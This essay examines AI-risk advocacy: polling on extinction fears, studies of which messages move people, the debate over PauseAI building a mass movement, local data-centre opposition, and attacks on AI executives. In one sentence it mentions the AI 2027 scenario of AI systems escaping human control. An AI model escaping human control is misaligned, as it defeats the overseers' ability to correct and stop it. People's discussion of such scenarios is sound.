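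Over the longer term, concern that AI could end humanity has risen among liberals but not conservatives. Between 2023 and 2026, it went from 42% to 61% among liberals and from 45% to 44% among conservatives (YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*). Some of the overall increase came before the attack, since a YouGov poll taken before it had already found more concern than in March 2025.

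Other worries soon competed for attention. In early October half of Americans were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, compared with 73% about the price of food and consumer goods and 74% about petrol and energy (Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026)). Just before the November elections, a poll found that the economy and living costs ranked well above AI among voters' concerns (EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026)).

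The political response was quick but weak. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence and invited other senators to a briefing on AI's dangers. The White House settled for the voluntary principles that companies accepted in September. When the Three Mile Island accident happened, by contrast, the United States already had a nuclear regulator, which stopped issuing operating licences for months and tightened its rules. No American agency licenses the training of AI models, so officials had no comparable power in July.

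By late November, the protests had continued and spread to more cities, but AI had not become a leading issue for voters. It may be too early to judge, since opponents of GM crops needed about three years to win a halt on approvals after the events of 1996. But the anti-nuclear movements in the United States and Germany drew huge crowds within weeks of an accident, because they could already mobilise tens of thousands of people.

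## Which messages move people to act on AI risk?

Messages about extinction make people somewhat more worried about it. But when researchers compare them with messages about jobs, children or the environment, the extinction messages come last or close to last at making people want to act. There is little evidence on what people do after reading any of these messages.

### What fear does

Psychologists have argued for decades about fear appeals, which describe a threat to change how people behave. Most of the research is about health. *Appeal to fear in health care* discusses a 1953 study by Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach, who found that anxious people may avoid thinking about the subject, become angry with the person warning them, or forget or play down the danger.

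The extended parallel process model, a widely used theory, tries to explain why the same warning can have opposite effects. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* describes the model as saying that frightened people either deal with the danger by doing what the message recommends or deal with their fear by resisting the message. They are more likely to do what it recommends if they believe that the action works and that they can carry it out. For example, a smoker who thinks she can't quit may look away from the warning picture on a cigarette packet.

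Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether people feel able to act. *Change of risk behaviour in young people* reports the view of Kok and colleagues that a threat changes behaviour only in people who do, and notes that critics called their reading of the evidence one-sided. *Appealing to Fear* (2015), a meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people. It found that fear appeals had a modest positive effect, which was larger when the message also told people what they could do. Fear appeals worked better for one-off actions than for repeated ones, so a frightening message may be more likely to get people to sign a petition than to volunteer for years.

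The effects of frightening messages are less certain for behaviour than for feelings. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* combined 13 studies and found that threatening messages frightened drivers a great deal but had no clear effect on measures of driving. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies it reviewed measured behaviour, and that study found that adding fear made no difference to tetanus vaccination rates.

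Research on climate messages shows a similar pattern. In *"Fear Won't Do It"* (2009), Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole found that disaster images caught people's attention but could make them feel helpless or see the problem as remote. In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published a test of 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Gloomy information made people more willing to share a climate message on social media. But none of the 11 got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for tree planting, and several made them do less.

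In a trial with Extinction Rebellion's British branch, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026, *Tell don't ask*) tested what people do outside a survey by randomly varying the advertisements shown to more than 350,000 Facebook users in three cities. People had said they would prefer gentle, polite messages, but according to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, they responded more to urgent ones that told them what to do, and to pictures of local flooding. Most research on AI messages relies on what people say will motivate them. Clicking on an advertisement is a very small action, but the trial's result is a reason to be cautious about that kind of evidence.

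### The AI experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common complaint that extinction warnings distract from the harms AI causes now. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the journal Nature told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. If the complaint is right, people who read about extinction should become less worried about harms such as bias or misinformation.

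The two researchers ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 of them American. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, present harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. The headlines about existential risks raised people's belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which every group thought more likely than an existential catastrophe.

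In the second experiment, however, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment did not reproduce this difference. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes the study as proof that the complaint is false. That conclusion is fair for people who read a few headlines, but critics also worry that talk of extinction takes up ministers' time and funders' money, which a survey of the public cannot test.

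Concern is not the same as action, and Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tried to get closer to it. Most of them work on communicating AI risk, including at the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, and each question showed four messages and asked which was most compelling and which least. On average, each person therefore saw each message about three times:

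15 × 4 ÷ 18 ≈ 3.3.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and existential risk came last. The abstract says existential risk was the worst theme "across all demographics", but it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Because the method makes people choose between messages, one that ranks last could still persuade someone who saw it alone.

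Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the result to people avoiding reminders of death, underestimating exponential growth and struggling to relate to dangers outside their own experience. They admit that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms affect how people respond to messages about AI. The third point helps explain why *The Day After* worked in 1983. They argue that people could imagine nuclear war because they had seen pictures of Hiroshima or had lived through the bombing of cities.

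Social Change Lab went further in March 2026, with a pre-registered trial that randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, reports the scores on its index of willingness to act:

| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
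| Human extinction | 14 |

The scores only compare the messages with one another, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of readers would act. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which shows that many people will do something small when asked. The essay doesn't break down the signatures by the harm each signer had read about, so we can't tell whether readers of the extinction message signed less often. In its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the Lab warned that messages that work in a controlled setting might fail outside it.

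The next table lists each outcome separately and adds two smaller pieces of evidence. In a pilot by Noah Wilson, people spent about three minutes on material about catastrophic risk and then reported how their views had changed. The economist Abel Brodeur tested messages about AI's energy use.

| Study | Outcome | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Concern | Extinction headlines raised concern about extinction without consistently lowering other concerns |
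| Wilson | Concern and policy support, as people judged their own change | 79% more concerned; 80% more supportive of regulation |
| Brodeur | Policy support | Negative messages raised support for regulation, whoever delivered them |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Which message people found most compelling | Jobs first, extinction last |
| Social Change Lab | Stated willingness to act, and a petition | Environment first, extinction last; over a quarter signed |

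Only Social Change Lab's trial reported a result for action. Hoes and Gilardi also offered people a petition, but their article doesn't report the results. None of these studies followed people to see whether they joined a group or went to a march.

Both studies that rank messages suggest that campaigners should emphasise something other than extinction, but they differ on what. Jobs came first in the American study and well behind the environment in the British one. This may be partly because the American study did not test environmental harm and the British one had no separate message about children. The best message may also differ between countries. In the United States, Democrats worry much more than Republicans about AI's effect on the environment, so a campaign that led with it could lose Republican support.

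Worry about jobs doesn't easily become political either. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about losing work but often thought it was up to them to retrain. Messages about extinction may also be less effective because of how campaigners usually describe the risk. In a 2023 comparison of stories about AI risk, *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* found that the most compelling was a fictional one about an identifiable victim of an AI-designed nerve agent.

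### Should campaigns lead with extinction?

Trippenbach and colleagues believe that AI could cause human extinction, but they advise campaigners to start with jobs and children. They think these issues can make voters care more about AI, and that politicians will not resist the industry until voters do. The entrepreneur agrees, and compares PauseAI's march of about 300 people in London with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. Signing a petition is much easier than marching, so the numbers exaggerate the difference. But the residents also had a specific request that their local officials could grant, an approach consistent with the research on fear.

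The entrepreneur also claims that extinction warnings are becoming less persuasive, because public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. He attributes the figures to the Seismic Foundation, but Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work there, describe that concern as steady at about 60%, so the claim weakens the case for other messages.

The argument is weakest in the step from everyday harms to extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbots and teenage suicide will lead to compulsory testing, independent audits and legal liability, which could later help control more dangerous systems. The entrepreneur points to Britain's Online Safety Act, which followed the death of a teenager, Molly Russell, and now covers far more than the content she saw. In 2025 California passed a law on companion chatbots and another on catastrophic risks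 from frontier AI. Passing both in one session does not show that the first helped the second, and he calls this link the least proven of his claims. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that such campaigns could stop at age limits on chatbots.

Even if the strategy succeeds, it will bring testing and audits, not a pause. Parents may be satisfied once children can't use chatbots, and residents once the data centre is moved to another county. Someone from PauseAI, writing under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, estimates that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints. The group keeps extinction as its main message to politicians and journalists so that it doesn't become a general anti-AI campaign. If the estimate is right, PauseAI has attracted many people with other complaints without changing its message.

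Others object that leading with a lesser worry is not candid. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, urged people to say what they believe about the danger. He thinks listeners respond better to a speaker who treats the concern as sensible than to one who seems embarrassed by it. His evidence is mostly his own experience, including with officials. The work of the British group ControlAI offers some support. Its three staff persuaded over a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures publicly, using warnings of extinction. However, a politician in a private meeting can hear the whole argument, unlike a person glancing at a leaflet.

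Candour also protects a group from the charge of hiding its aims, which opponents can make if it recruits people over jobs while its leaders mainly want to prevent extinction. Critics of Irreplaceable already make this charge. But an openly extinction-only campaign turns some people away. One commenter on the entrepreneur's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum said he would not join one because he thinks its arguments are wrong and help AI companies with their marketing. He would join a movement about harms that are already visible.

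Campaigners can put jobs or children first and still say openly that they fear extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that warning of extinction need not weaken concern about jobs or children, though they did not test whether it would put recruits off. The most important question for a pause is whether people who join over jobs later come to support one. A trial could recruit people with different messages and ask them again months later, but none of these studies did so.

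### Deadlines

Climate campaigners have used dates to make a slow problem urgent. In October 2018 the IPCC reported that keeping warming to 1.5°C, with little or no overshoot, would mean cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. The Guardian wrote in its headline that the world had 12 years "to limit climate change catastrophe". In January 2019 the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said young people felt that the world would end in 12 years if nobody dealt with climate change. She later said she had not meant it literally, but by then many people had mistaken the deadline for cutting emissions for a prediction of when the world would end.

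Myles Allen, a climate scientist who helped write the IPCC report, asked protesters in 2019 to stop using the deadline this way. He said harm was already happening and every half a degree mattered, but the report described no cliff edge at 1.5°C. Greta Thunberg had a similar problem after she shared a warning on Twitter in June 2018 that climate change would wipe out humanity unless people stopped using fossil fuels within five years. In 2023 critics mocked the tweet, which she had deleted by then, as a failed prophecy, although it did not say that everyone would be dead by that year.

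2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than the late 19th-century average. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) put it at about 1.55°C. The limit in the Paris climate agreement refers to a long-term average, so scientists had to explain that a single year above 1.5°C did not break it. No wave of protest like that of 2019 followed. Within two weeks of the WMO's announcement, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the agreement.

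Predicted dates for the arrival of powerful AI are riskier for campaigners than climate targets. The 1.5°C target came from a process that governments had agreed to, and every further tenth of a degree still matters after a target is missed, so climate campaigners can keep making the same demand. AI campaigners who name a year have only a disputed forecast to rely on. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, described AI systems escaping human control within a few years. The group considered 2027 the single most likely year for some of the key events and thought a later date quite possible, but the title gives only the year. Trippenbach and colleagues say the scenario won brief media attention that did not automatically turn into public action.

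Campaigners can create urgency without predicting when superintelligence will arrive, by treating a meeting, a vote or a licensing decision as a deadline. Stop the AI Race held its November rally just before Trump and Xi were due to meet, which gave supporters a reason to come that week and two leaders to address.

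## Should AI risk advocates build a mass movement?

AI risk advocates need organised supporters, but there is little evidence that they can build a single mass movement for a pause. In 2026, the AI opponents who won most often in the United States were residents fighting local data centres, mainly over electricity bills, water and pollution.

### PauseAI's case

Da Rui and Fournes begin with a politician who already agrees with them. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, accepted PauseAI's position at the group's Brussels conference in February 2026 but asked for more public support. A politician like her would have to oppose an industry that her own government is courting, when no voters are asking her to. Da Rui and Fournes conclude that better briefings will not solve this, and that politicians need to see voters who care about AI risk and will remember it at the next election.

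They think a pause requires a public mandate, agreement among experts and leaders, political will in several major powers, a technical plan, and people ready to turn a sudden event into political action. PauseAI wants to supply the mandate, the political will and the people, and mostly leaves expert agreement and the technical plan to others.

Their argument about timing comes from Mark and Paul Engler's *This Is an Uprising* (2016). The Englers call a sudden surge of participation, far beyond a movement's regular members, a "moment of the whirlwind". Such moments pass quickly, so a movement needs local groups and trained organisers beforehand. The German protests after Fukushima fit this account. So does PauseAI's own experience in the autumn, when many volunteers joined but the marches hardly grew. PauseAI had warned in June that newcomers were already arriving faster than it could take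 them in.

PauseAI also relies on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that movements impress politicians by showing worthiness (supporters seem respectable), unity (they want the same thing), numbers and commitment (they give up something for the cause). PauseAI has a tool that lets people email their representatives in under a minute, and its first joint campaign produced thousands of emails in fourteen countries. That demonstrates numbers, but sending such a quick email shows little commitment.

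The activist Bill Moyer argued that a movement needs people in four roles to last, and tends to stall when one role is missing or crowds out the others. Da Rui and Fournes apply his scheme to AI as follows.

| Role | What people in it do | AI examples |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen | Make concern about the problem normal and respectable | Geoffrey Hinton, science educators |
| Change agent | Organise the public and build coalitions | PauseAI |
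| Reformer | Draft policy and brief politicians | ControlAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| Rebel | Force the issue onto the agenda through defiance | Groups that build on general anti-AI feeling |

PauseAI also protests, but says its aim is to show how many supporters it has, not to rebel. Da Rui and Fournes admit that the scheme is a rule of thumb.

Their plan for growth has better evidence. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied applicants to Freedom Summer, a dangerous voter registration campaign in Mississippi in 1964. Those who went believed in the cause about as strongly as those who withdrew, but they had more friends taking part and more organising experience. PauseAI therefore trains organisers who train others. Its French branch has more than a hundred paying members and started ten local groups in about six months. Fournes is over 80% confident that ten times the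 money would produce a large, effective movement within two years, which is a bold forecast given the branch's size.

### Leicht's objections

The policy writer Anton Leicht thinks a mass movement would do more harm than good. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), he argues first that useful policies change too fast for a movement to keep up. A group that had campaigned for a pause at the level of GPT-4, or for a fixed limit on the computing used in training, would now have an unworkable demand, and its members might treat any change to it as a betrayal. Da Rui and Fournes reply that a movement needs one clear demand, and that they would back a better one if it emerged.

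The history of the nuclear freeze movement supports PauseAI's approach. Protesters in the 1980s helped push Reagan into arms talks, even though the eventual treaty looked nothing like a freeze. A general demand can also stay relevant after changes that would make a technical one obsolete. For example, PauseAI's Czech branch proposes letting a regulator block models stronger than GPT-5, a limit it will have to keep updating.

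Leicht also says that campaigners cannot tell whether they are succeeding. Road safety campaigners could watch deaths fall and move on from seat belts to car design or speed limits. No such number exists for extinction risk, and an apparent win could make things worse, for example if companies stopped releasing their most advanced models but kept using them internally. Da Rui and Fournes count members, emails and events, which measure the movement rather than the risk. Leicht's argument is stronger, since XR's founders became discouraged even though they could track emissions.

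Leicht's third worry is that other grievances will take over. A movement large enough to matter would have to draw on fears about jobs, the environment and big technology companies, which are easier to campaign on than extinction. To prevent this, PauseAI binds its national groups to a charter and can withdraw their right to use its name. These rules control what the groups say but not what their members care about. PauseAI reports that people who joined February's London march over present harms came to support a pause on their own at the assembly afterwards. But its partner Pull the Plug left extinction out of its call for the December march. The historical evidence supports Leicht's concern, since politicians who mainly disliked Reagan took up the Freeze in the 1980s.

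Leicht's fourth objection is that sponsored protest discredits real support. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws. Leicht attributes the result to popular anger on the right, voiced by Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, which nobody could dismiss as the work of AI safety funders. He argues that politicians treat a few thousand activists as a sign of a wider mood, but stop doing so once they learn that someone organised them. Da Rui and Fournes reply that people's worry puts almost no pressure on anyone unless someone organises it.

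The record gives this objection only limited support. The Freeze won referendums despite Reagan's claim that foreign agents had helped to start it. In 2026 critics said that national funders were behind local groups opposing data centres, but voters still backed the groups' demands. The accusation could hurt PauseAI more, since it has no election results to point to.

Finally, Leicht fears that radicals will damage experts' credibility. He accepts that a radical group can help moderates if the public can tell the two apart, and the studies of radical flanks support this. But he doubts that people will distinguish between AI groups that share donors. A dispute in the comments on PauseAI's own article illustrates the problem. PauseAI and PauseAI US are separate organisations, but one commenter said nobody could judge either organisation without the other. He accused the leader of PauseAI US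 of vicious personal attacks on him and others. Another commenter said the public would credit or blame both organisations for whatever either did.

Leicht recommends narrow groups that speak for real constituencies, such as workers or artists, instead of a mass movement. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that combined work on AI safety with campaigning against AI-made images of child abuse. Such groups can't drift far from their purpose, and their mistakes don't damage safety experts. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First called Leicht's attitude a kind of "anti-politics". McCoy said that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape the result.

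Narrow groups can win audits and legal liability, but they have no particular reason to ask for a worldwide halt. Whether they are enough depends on what someone thinks would prevent a catastrophe.

### Local opposition to data centres

Opponents of data centres already have the kind of constituency that PauseAI wants to build. Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups in the United States grew from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 in March 2026. In New Brunswick, New Jersey, more than 300 people came to a council meeting in a room for 80. The council unanimously dropped the plan for a small data centre less than two weeks after it became public.

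Local opposition led to the cancellation of two data center projects in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to figures from the news site Heatmap cited in Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). The table uses a broader count that includes delays, with figures from Fortune (2026), Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

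| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | at least 48 | $156 billion |
| January–March 2026 | at least 75 | about $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

Estimates of data center cancellations for July to September 2026 vary widely. Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, reports 16 projects stopped, and McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, values the investment halted at $64 billion. Heatmap's figure for the same months is about $130 billion, and its total for the first nine months of 2026 is at least $260 billion, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). About half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were canceled. All the trackers show far greater losses than in 2024.

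On 3 November, voters supported new limits or requirements for data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of under a thousand people. Citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures (Mother Jones, *Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026). One measure in Kansas imposes a ten-year ban on sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Others are milder, applying only to sites above 25 megawatts or lasting 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already have approval.

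None of this has stopped the building boom. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) used satellite images to track construction. Developers started 28% less capacity between July and September than in the previous quarter, but October was the second-busiest month on record. Sites totalling 58 gigawatts were under construction, almost as much as the 65 gigawatts already running. Future projects may have more trouble, because nine states, with 41% of planned capacity, now have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause on data centres.

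Supporters of an AI pause could gain from local opposition to data centres, since training larger models takes more of them. But developers can move a project to another town or country, and residents may settle for less than a halt. In July a House committee voted 52 to 0 for a bill to make large data centres pay for their own grid upgrades. That would address complaints about electricity bills without slowing AI. PauseAI steers conversations about data centres back to the risk of human extinction, whereas John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, wants campaigners to "run full speed ahead" towards people worried about data centres.

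The data-centre campaigns support PauseAI's claim that politicians respond to organised voters. They also support Leicht's alternative, because local groups with narrow demands got politicians to respond without a mass movement about AI safety.

### Artists, unions and job losses

Artists and unions have won limits on AI through strikes. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for almost five months in 2023. Their new contract prevents studios from requiring writers to use AI, but it does not restrict the companies that develop it. The writers could refuse to work, a form of pressure that few PauseAI volunteers have. In 2026 PauseAI France found six partner organisations for a campaign that used worries about jobs to introduce the larger risks. The group held demonstrations in three cities on the same day and estimates that supporters sent over a thousand emails to decision-makers.

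Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, argue that job losses could create mass support for a permanent ban on advanced AI research. If AI quickly replaced workers in many countries, unions would have a shared reason to demand a ban, and could coordinate across borders better than small AI safety groups can. Small business owners might join them.

Job losses would have to be rapid. If jobs disappeared slowly, governments could calm people with small concessions, and workers might blame themselves for not learning new skills. Trippenbach and colleagues found some of this self-blame in their focus groups. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that safety advocates might support faster automation in the short run and oppose measures that soften its effects.

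They admit that this plan is "ethically dubious". Mass unemployment could also bring authoritarian governments to power or leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI. They still prefer their plan to a proposal by three other philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, to let AI accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban. But their plan would need some advocates to speed up automation while others organised the workers it hurt, and it might collapse if the public found out. It would also mean that critics who accuse the movement of manipulation were right.

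Even without the deception, the strategy may come too late, because AI could become dangerous before it replaces many workers. Protests over job loss have also failed to stop technology before. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, had an immediate grievance and wide local support, but the government defeated them with troops. Unemployed workers today might prefer to demand income or new jobs rather than a halt to AI.

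### Threats and violence

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat that it linked to a man who had been active in Stop AI. Stop AI said it had expelled him and warned the police, and that it remained committed to nonviolence.

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about extinction risk and reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Within two days police arrested two other people, reportedly unconnected to the first man, for shooting at the house. Transformer found that many people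 outside the AI world cheered the attack on social media.

The Center for AI Safety had already parted with Sherman over violent language, little more than two weeks after hiring him to lead its public engagement. Clips had surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' labs. He said he regretted the words and had meant that people would want to shut down AI development.

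Nobody seems to have measured whether these events reduced support for the AI risk movement. Voters' fear of losing control of AI had hardly changed by October 2026, so the attacks probably did not reduce that fear much. They could still have made people less willing to join or listen to a group. The violent protests of the 1960s in Dickens's review reduced support for their cause among white voters, but those were large riots, not attacks by individuals.

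Warnings of extinction might also push a few people towards violence. Transformer argues that climate activists talked about existential stakes for decades without a wave of attacks on oil executives, and that organising gives angry people something better to do. This is plausible, although the man arrested in April had already found PauseAI. But a public chat server is a weak form of organisation, and a local group that meets in person has a better chance of noticing when a member becomes dangerous.

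### What the inside game won

People working inside companies and governments have achieved more than the protesters so far, though some of their gains did not last.

| Measure | What happened |
|---|---|
| President Biden's executive order on AI, 2023 | President Trump rescinded it in January 2025 |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2023 | It still tests new models |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | The EU moved to dilute and delay it |
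| SB 1047, a California bill on the largest models, 2024 | The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it |
| California's law on frontier AI, 2025 | In force |

SB 1047 would have required safety plans and outside audits. Leading AI companies opposed the bill, and supporters of a mass movement often cite its veto as proof that making a proposal moderate does not protect it. A narrower law, with Encode among its sponsors, passed a year later, which fits Leicht's argument better.

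Insiders also helped build the companies they now want to restrain. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI testing organisation METR, has said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who long relied on persuading experts, now address the public.

Outside pressure can make institutions that work with AI companies more effective. In 2025 some 60 British politicians signed a PauseAI letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The article that first reported the letter also revealed that the company had not given the UK's AI institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A few months later, the company gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The timing does not prove that the letter caused the change, but the request was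 small and the company could grant it at once.

Da Rui and Fournes argue that organised voters would also protect a law after it passed. Biden's order was especially easy to undo because the next president could revoke it alone. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 has lasted much longer. Before it passed, Friends of the Earth had persuaded more than 100,000 people to contact their MPs, and the House of Commons approved it by 463 votes to 3. That campaign needed organised supporters and a bill that both main parties could accept, but not millions of protesters.
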